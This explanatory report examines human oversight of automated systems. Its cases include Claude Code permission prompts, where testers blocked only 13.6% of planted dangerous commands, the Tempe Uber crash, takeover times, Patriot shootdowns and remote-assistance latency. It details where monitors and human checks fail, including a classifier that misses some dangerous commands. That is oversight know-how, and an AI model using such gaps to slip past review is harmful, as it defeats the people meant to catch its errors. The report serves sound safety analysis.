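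Real overseers may set the threshold higher still. They have to guess the error rate from experience, and someone who has seen 500 safe actions in a row may expect no errors at all. They also feel the burden of an interruption immediately, while the harm from an error may come later or fall on somebody else. A threshold that suits ordinary days is also wrong when an attack on the system suddenly makes dangerous actions common.

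An organisation therefore needs to know whether its reviewers miss errors or suspect them but rarely act. A clearer display may raise sensitivity, but it will not help much in the second case. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious lowers their threshold for intervening, but it also leads to more needless stops.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. In manual mode, it asks for permission before taking certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead. Anthropic published this figure to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

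The 97% approval rate is very weak evidence of whether anyone is checking the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Most of the 3% that users refuse could be safe but unwanted requests. Finding out whether people are checking requires looking at what they do with the dangerous prompts.

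Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. A classifier given the same commands blocked 937 (89%).

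The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure rests on six cases, but it suggests that the human check was weakest on these commands, where it would have been most useful.

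Testers also blocked dangerous commands less often as prompts accumulated, from about 17% of the time early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This could be fading attention, a rising threshold for blocking, or both. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate, and without one the two explanations can't be separated. A catch rate of 13.6% could come from someone with a sensitivity of 2 who stops only one safe command in 1,000, or from someone who can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones and stops 13.6% of all commands at random. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

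The classifier's score has a similar gap, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have stopped in the same test, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, so the classifier doesn't block everything. It is also hard to say how the artificial setting affected the testers, who may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or careful because they knew they were being evaluated.

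Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Overall, there is good evidence that this sort of approval prompt is a poor safeguard for the average user, but the evidence is much weaker for specialists who review a few risky changes. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

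The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people judge better when asked about fewer, larger decisions. Users see a plan of what the agent intends to do before the work begins, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work so they can approve one step. However, a rejection is not necessarily a correct judgement about safety, since users may want a different feature, and a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that users don't treat approval of plans as a formality.

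### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

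| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
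| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged as the operator took over | Turned the wheel |

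The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

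The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

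The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. But it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it. Several other protections were missing that night:

- **The car's own emergency braking.** Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, partly because their radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
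- **A second operator.** Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars.
- **Supervision of the operator.** A camera filmed the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used them to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

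Uber had delayed braking by one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In signal detection terms, it set a strict threshold for the machine and relied on the human operator to catch what the machine missed. The operator had her own reasons to expect that nothing would happen, and the system did not alert her when the delay began, so she had to notice the emergency herself.

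### Planted errors and other remedies

Airport security tests its screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener responds, and then reveals that the threat was fake. Planted errors also work for testing other overseers. Anthropic's altered prompts and the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment are two examples.

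Planting errors lets an organisation measure the overseer's catch rate, which it can't get from its log of overrides. It can also change the overseer's behaviour, because someone who sees errors more often has reason to lower their threshold for stopping an action. Suppose planted errors raise the total error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the overseer in the earlier table adjusts fully. The overseer will then catch 58% of real errors instead of 17%, but will also stop 3.6% of correct actions, up from 0.16%. Over a million real actions, that is about 410 more errors caught and 34,000 more needless stops. The change is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 84 times as much harm as a needless stop, which is easily true of missing a bomb on an aircraft but not of letting an AI assistant send a badly worded email.

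A handful of planted errors also can't measure an individual's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too easy, the measured rate will be too high, and if they share some telltale feature, overseers may learn to spot only that feature.

Training has had modest effects. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives, while those taught about automation bias and its typical errors followed 2.59, or 43%. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, nor did displaying the word "verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced the number of unprompted events that students missed.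 These results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, in their review, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because the second student also had multiplication problems to do. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, again mainly to record events. That person's presence could still help in a way the experiment did not test, by making it harder for the driver to watch television.

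Drills are better at teaching people what to do than at keeping them attentive. The Tempe operator had completed Uber's training programme, which included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Rotation is also poor at keeping people attentive if the intervals are too long. After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. That rule would not have helped in Tempe, where the operator had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes. For people who approve an agent's actions, limiting decisions may make more sense than limiting hours. Anthropic's figures suggest that 50 prompts is too many, though its study did not test whether a break would restore people's attention.

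Uber's new cameras addressed the Tempe failure more directly by sounding a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds and sending a report to a supervisor. The Tempe operator had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the three minutes before the crash, so such a system would probably have caught her well before it happened. The NTSB did not measure how much the cameras helped operators detect hazards, and a camera cannot confirm that someone facing the road is thinking about it.

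Asking people less often is the remedy that best fits the evidence on habitual approval. A filter that passes on only doubtful cases reduces wrong overrides and gives the overseer reason to expect an error. The tutors in the three-month study found their work more stimulating once they could filter the conversations and choose where to focus. Claude Code's auto mode works on a similar principle. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's test, however, the classifier would have let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands without human review, so an organisation that relies on a filter also needs to plant errors among the cases the filter classifies as safe.

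## How much time a person needs to take over

The whole intervention chain has to finish before the harm occurs. If *T* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, this time condition is:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the machine's response < *T*

In a car, the machine's response is mostly braking. For a remote operator, network delay also counts towards the total.

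### A driver at 30 metres per second

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and a stationary lorry blocks the lane ahead. The system cannot deal with the lorry and alerts the driver, who starts braking 2.72 seconds later, the average in a large review of takeover experiments (described below). The car travels 82 metres in that time. If it then slows at a steady 5 m/s², it needs another 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. It therefore needs 172 metres in total, so the alert has to come at least 5.7 seconds before the car would reach the lorry at 30 m/s.

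Braking takes six seconds but uses up only three seconds of warning, because the car's average speed while braking is half its original speed. The driver therefore has the length of the warning minus three seconds in which to notice, understand, decide and act. With six seconds' warning (180 metres), the results are:

| Driver starts braking after | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
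| 1 second | 120 m | Stops 60 m before the lorry |
| 2.72 seconds | 172 m | Stops 8 m before the lorry |
| 5 seconds | 240 m | Hits the lorry at 88 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 390 m | Hits the lorry at full speed |

A driver who misses the three-second deadline by two seconds still hits the lorry at more than 80% of the original speed. Braking at 8 m/s² would give the driver only about one more second.

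### What takeover experiments measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 values averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

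Many of the studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which shows what made drivers faster or slower:

| Difference between conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
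| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration, not by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers took longer to take over when more time was available, so the averages partly reflect what drivers chose to do rather than how fast they could have acted. Someone with extra time may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, although older people generally react more slowly. It also makes a short takeover time hard to interpret, since drivers are often fastest in the most dangerous situations.

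The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times have an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 11 would then need more than 5 seconds, 1 in 47 more than 7 seconds, and 1 in 370 more than 10 seconds. These figures are illustrative, and a real population would also include some drivers who had fallen asleep.

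The experiments probably understate this tail of slow responses. Some participants never responded, and the reported averages left them out. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many had practised. A driver on the road may face a first emergency after months without one. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot show how much time is safe.

Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a newer review of 100 articles, compares them with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. Those takeovers averaged only 1.14 seconds. However, the people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is of little use for estimating how long a driver who is watching a film would need.

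### Touching the controls and driving well

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding why they need to. Liang and colleagues separate this physical readiness, which takes about the same time in very different situations, from the first conscious input, which is only the beginning of manual driving. Researchers commonly count an input as conscious when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

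Several experiments found that drivers with little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Regaining full control can take much longer. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. The lorry calculation is a fairly easy case because the driver only has to brake hard in a straight line. If the automation switches off on a bend in heavy traffic, the driver may respond quickly but not safely.

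Liang and colleagues call the time a driver has left over the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time the system allows − time the driver takes

If a system allows 7 seconds and the driver takes 2.72, the buffer is about 4.3 seconds. A negative buffer means the system stops driving before the driver is ready. If the buffer is very large, drivers may treat the early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Earlier reviews concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Liang and colleagues would prefer systems to adapt the time to the driver and the situation, but their account of how to do so is still a hypothesis.

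Zhang and colleagues suggest putting less effort into new kinds of alert and more into longer-range sensors. Sound and vibration alerts already work, and a better alert might save a few tenths of a second. At 30 m/s, a sensor that reliably recognises a lorry 60 metres further away gives the driver two more seconds.

### The ten-second transition demand

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure has occurred, in which case it may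 start at once.

During the 10 seconds, the system, not the driver, must keep driving and handle any emergency. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as the risk of a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a car travelling at 30 m/s, a stationary lorry becomes such a risk when it is 90 metres away, and the system must then brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

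If the driver never responds to the demand, a car at 30 m/s that holds its speed travels 300 metres in the first 10 seconds. It then slows at no more than about 4 m/s², so it needs at least another 7.5 seconds and 113 metres to stop. For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must therefore issue the demand at least 413 metres ahead so that the car can stop in time.

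The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning and, within another 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. If the car uses all the time allowed and then starts to stop as early as permitted, 55 seconds will have passed. At 30 m/s it travels more than 1.6 kilometres in that time, and there may be nobody able to take over at any point. This is tolerable because the regulation requires the system to drive safely on its own.

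Newer UN rules cover a much wider range of automated vehicles. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

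According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, the new rules separate features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from features that do not. A system that relies on a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal made during the drafting, the engineering standards body SAE insisted that both kinds of feature should aim to stop somewhere safe and lawful, whether or not a fallback user is present.

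The new rules also change what a manufacturer has to prove. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts relied more on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring could help with slow takeovers, since a record of thousands of real handovers would include the rare slow ones that small experiments miss. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China has kept the same basic safeguard in its mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over.

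### How much credit engineers give to human action

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, and they avoided depending on operators in the first minutes of an accident. German nuclear standards adopted a convention known as the 30-minute rule, which requires automatic systems to keep the plant safe for the first half hour without help from operators. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times, which vary with the type of event, before designers may count on an operator's action. Operators may still act sooner, but a design does not pass if the plant's safety depends on their doing so.

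The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts numbers on this caution. Engineers usually call it by its report number, NUREG/CR-1278. Its standard curve estimates the probability that a control-room team has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event some time after a clear signal:

| Time since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
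|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

These are expert judgements, and the handbook treats the values for 10 to 30 minutes as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that operators will not diagnose the problem within the first minute. The values cover only diagnosis, so the time needed to carry out the remedy is additional. The specific times do not apply to driving, because a person needs far less than ten minutes to understand a hazard such as a lorry in the road. However, the practice of treating human failure as a probability that depends on the time available does apply.

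Chemical engineers have a simpler method, called layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous fault will begin and multiply that by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. They commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. They can use a figure as low as one in ten only if the alarm is clear, the operator has enough time, and whatever caused the fault has not also disabled the alarm. If a fault occurs once in 10 years, an operator under these conditions reduces the expected rate of accidents to once in 100 years, and any further reduction has to come from other safeguards.

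Many human overseers of newer systems would reduce the rate of harm by less than the nine-tenths that a chemical engineer would allow for a good alarm response. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, for example, people failed to block 86% of the dangerous commands, so as a layer of protection they would have reduced the rate of harm by about a seventh.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. All three airmen aboard died. Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar detects. Depending on the mode, it then either recommends firing and waits for a person to approve, or fires unless a person stops it.

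In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It appeared to be heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to launch, and they fired in self-defence, relying on the computer's mistaken classification.

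A minute is more than 20 times as long as the average driver takes to respond, but it was not enough because the crew could learn so little in it. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning. The inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been wrong if the object had been a missile, and the crew had no good way to tell.

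In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported on Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which people could not keep up. In Iraq, however, flights by friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. A missile warning was therefore much more likely to be false than it would have been in a heavy attack, and operators who trusted the software had little chance of noticing.

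Enough time is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Power station engineers can reasonably expect a correct diagnosis to become more likely as the minutes pass, because the control room keeps supplying information. The Patriot crew had a deadline and little new information, so another 20 seconds would have helped only if their screens had shown something new.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is based partly on video from the car and a school camera. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around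 the front of it and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries.

A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The account describes no action by the agent before the impact, and it is hard to see what the agent could have done. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres a second. If the agent had been watching and had responded as fast as the average driver in the experiments, the car would still have travelled nearly 21 metres before the brakes came on. The NTSB does not say how long the girl was visible, but a child who runs out from between two vehicles is usually visible for much less time than that response would take.

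Remote assistance can help once a car has stopped and can safely wait, as in Austin, but it cannot prevent a harm that begins and ends within two or three seconds. Protection against such a harm has to come from the car's automatic braking or from decisions people made before the car entered the street.

### Authority exercised beforehand

A veto stops something during an event, so it works only if the person has enough time to act. People can also exercise authority by limiting in advance where, when and how a system may act. They can take weeks to decide on those limits because they do so before the danger appears.

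The streets around a school at drop-off time are a foreseeable hazard. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation of the Santa Monica collision and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The robotaxi was below the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so a car may obey the speed limit and still drive too fast for the conditions. An operator could keep empty cars off such streets for half an hour each morning, or make them drive more slowly there.

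Speed has a large effect because braking distance grows with its square. A car that takes half a second to react and then slows at 5 m/s² needs 9.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, 7.9 metres from 15 mph and 4.2 metres from 10 mph. A speed limit set the day before can therefore shorten the stopping distance by several metres, which no distant observer could do in the moment. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the collision, and these figures do not show that a slower car would have missed the girl.

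Regulation 157 relies heavily on the same kind of authority. It lets lane-keeping systems operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h, but the UN later raised the cap to 130 km/h. At a steady deceleration of 5 m/s², the higher cap increases the braking distance from 28 to 130 metres, so the sensors have to recognise obstacles much further away.

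For software agents, designers can sometimes lengthen *T* directly. A payment program can hold each transfer for an hour before sending it, giving a person time to investigate. The delay does little harm if the recipient does not need the money immediately. A car cannot postpone a collision this way, although driving more slowly has a similar effect.

Limits set in advance fail when nobody foresees the danger or when the limits rest on wrong assumptions. The British inquiry criticised the rules Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The rules covered many types of missile from around the world, and the inquiry said they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Officers could have considered that change before the war, with intelligence the crew did not have and without a one-minute deadline.

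## What a remote operator can see and do over a network link

A remote operator depends on a network link to see the road and control the car, whereas a driver who takes over from inside does both directly. The link delays both the picture and the commands, removes some of the picture's detail, and sometimes fails altogether. How much this matters depends on what the operator is there to do.

### Driving, advising and stopping from a distance

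In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. Because that person is the driver, video and commands have to flow continuously.

In remote assistance, as in the Austin case, the remote person only advises and the vehicle's software keeps driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the role to a dispatcher's when talking to a human lorry driver. Aurora's driverless lorries request advice about things like an unusual road closure, but the company built them so that nobody can steer or brake them remotely. Its letter responds to questions that US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent to seven companies in February 2026.

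The powers of remote assistance agents vary across the seven replies. According to May Mobility's letter, its agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Motional's agents can suggest a path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

When a remote operator commands a vehicle to stop, the vehicle's software determines how. Motional's agents can also send this command, for example near an emergency scene. A stop takes only one short message, so it tolerates delay better than steering does. Knowing when to send the command is harder than sending it, because at a company like Waymo nobody watches any vehicle continuously.

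Remote advice can be hard to distinguish from remote driving. Waymo says in its letter that it does not use remote driving, but it also describes a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

### One request, from car to agent and back

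Waymo's letter gives enough detail to follow a single request:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent with the right certification for it.
3. The agent studies the scene and answers, or suggests a path.
4. The answer travels back to the car.
5. The car's software compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, and uses or rejects it.

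The median network delay in each direction is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". If it took five seconds, the network would account for only 0.3 seconds with an agent in the United States and 0.5 seconds with one in the Philippines, and queuing and human thought would take up the rest.

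For remote assistance, then, the time a person takes to answer is usually a bigger problem than the network, because the street can change in the meantime. The companies rely on the car to notice such changes. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Zoox likewise says in its letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. This protection works only for things the car can detect and interpret itself.

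### Three ways to measure latency

Latency figures that look alike can measure different things:

- **One-way latency** is the time a message takes to get from one end of the link to the other.
- **Round-trip latency** is the time for a message to go out and a reply to come back.
- **Camera-to-screen latency**, which engineers call glass-to-glass, is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. It includes compressing, sending, decoding and displaying the video.

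Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured command and video delays on a modified Kia Soul in Luxembourg City, using a commercial 5G network. A command and its reply took 47 ms on average. Video took 202 ms to get from camera to screen, and occasionally more than 300 ms. The researchers measured the video delay by filming a running clock beside its image on the operator's screen, a method they consider accurate to about 50 ms. Even with that margin of error, a company that quoted only the round trip for commands would understate the delay in what its operators see by a factor of about four.

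A remote driver has to cope with the combined delay of the video, the command and the car's response. In Luxembourg, Testouri and colleagues found that their car sometimes carried out steering commands up to 750 ms late. Part of that lag came from the steering system, so a faster network would not remove all of it. They considered the system safe only below 20 km/h, but they based this on the delays and did not test how well people drove.

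### How delay causes overcorrection

The distance a vehicle travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay, so at 30 m/s it travels 15 metres in 0.5 seconds. The table shows this distance for a total delay of 0.5 seconds, along with the full stopping distance if the operator also needs one second to react and the car then slows at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Total distance to stop |
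|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | 0.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 2.2 m | 8.7 m |
| 67 mph (30 m/s) | 15 m | 135 m |

Delay can also make the operator oversteer. Suppose the car drifts to the left. The operator steers right, sees no change for half a second, and steers further right. By the time the screen shows the car back in the middle of its lane, the car has passed the middle and is still turning. The operator then corrects to the left, just as late, and the car begins to weave.

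Engineers describe this with phase lag, which expresses the delay as a fraction of one full weave, where a full weave is 360 degrees:

phase lag = 360° × *f* × *τ*

Here *f* is the number of weaves per second and *τ* is the total delay in seconds. If a car takes two seconds to weave left, right and back again, *f* is 0.5. A delay of 0.5 seconds then produces a lag of 90 degrees, which means the operator is responding to where the car was a quarter of a weave ago. With a delay of one second the lag is 180 degrees, so the operator steers right when the car is already too far right. Weaving can start when the lag from the delay is well below 180 degrees, because the car adds its own lag between the turn of the wheel, which first changes its heading, and the later change in its lane position. Slower, gentler corrections reduce *f* and so reduce the lag, but they are usually practical only at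 low speed.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, showed how suddenly control can break down. Instead of people, they used a program that kept a simulated car in its lane by camera at about 30 km/h. It made 30 runs with each combination of delays:

| Video delay | Command delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 10 ms | 30 |
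| 136 ms | about 10 ms | 28 |
| 211 ms | about 10 ms | 15 |
| 287 ms | about 10 ms | 11 |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 9 |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 3 |

The first extra 75 ms of video delay made little difference, but the next 75 ms cut the number of completed runs almost in half. The total delay seems to matter more than how it is split between video and commands. The program completed 11 runs with a video delay of 287 ms and a command delay of 10 ms, and 9 runs with delays of 211 ms and 83 ms, which add up to almost the same total. The exact limits apply only to this program, which could not learn to allow for the delay as a person might.

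### How well people drive with a delay

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested 20 licensed drivers in a simulator. Each driver made a double lane change between cones five times at each of seven delays, from 0 to 900 ms. At 300 ms, drivers followed the path about as accurately as with no delay. Their error was 19% larger at 400 ms, 59% larger at 500 ms and nearly four times as large at 900 ms.

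Lim and colleagues advise caution at delays of 300 ms or more, although the first clear difference from no delay came at 500 ms and the increase at 400 ms could be chance. But drivers partly maintained their accuracy by slowing down, taking about 20% longer at 300 ms than with no delay. At 500 ms they sped up again, which the researchers interpret as giving up on careful control. Experience helped when the delay was short, but at 900 ms even people with more than ten years of driving experience lost control. The number of cones hit is a poor measure of performance at the longest delays, because some cars left the track completely and missed the cones.

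Delay and poor video often occur together because a weak mobile signal causes both. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) therefore varied the two separately in *Driving Through the Network*. Their 25 participants drove a simulated car through situations where an automated car might need help, including a construction site, a broken railway crossing and passengers getting off a bus. Each person drove once with the best available link and four times with worse links, which combined 100 or 300 ms of added delay with video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second.

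With 300 ms of added delay and the better video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the speed on the best link. With the same delay and the poorer video, people drove significantly slower. This suggests that better video can compensate for some delay, at least in its effect on speed.

However, the simulator already had a lag of about 413 ms before the researchers added any delay, so "300 ms" in this experiment meant a total of roughly 700 ms. Nobody drove with less than that baseline lag, so the result does not show that a total delay of 300 ms is harmless. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 300 ms in Lim's experiment, which is the delay the researchers applied to the commands.

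Operators who keep up their speed despite a delay may still drive less safely. Participants reversed their steering more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, as the phase-lag account predicts. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with the longer delay, but crashes were rare enough that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also recommend monitoring operators' heart rates for signs of overload. Their evidence for this is hard to interpret because the published estimates show both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising, when one should fall as the other rises.

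Simulations like these can show that delay makes control harder and that low speed and clear video help, but they cannot establish how much delay is safe on the road. The simulated delay was constant, whereas the delay on a real mobile connection fluctuates as the car moves from one mast to the next. Almost all the participants were in their twenties or thirties, and no real pedestrians were at risk. A few hundred short drives also contain too few crashes to reveal a rare but serious danger.

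### Speed limits and remote-driving collisions

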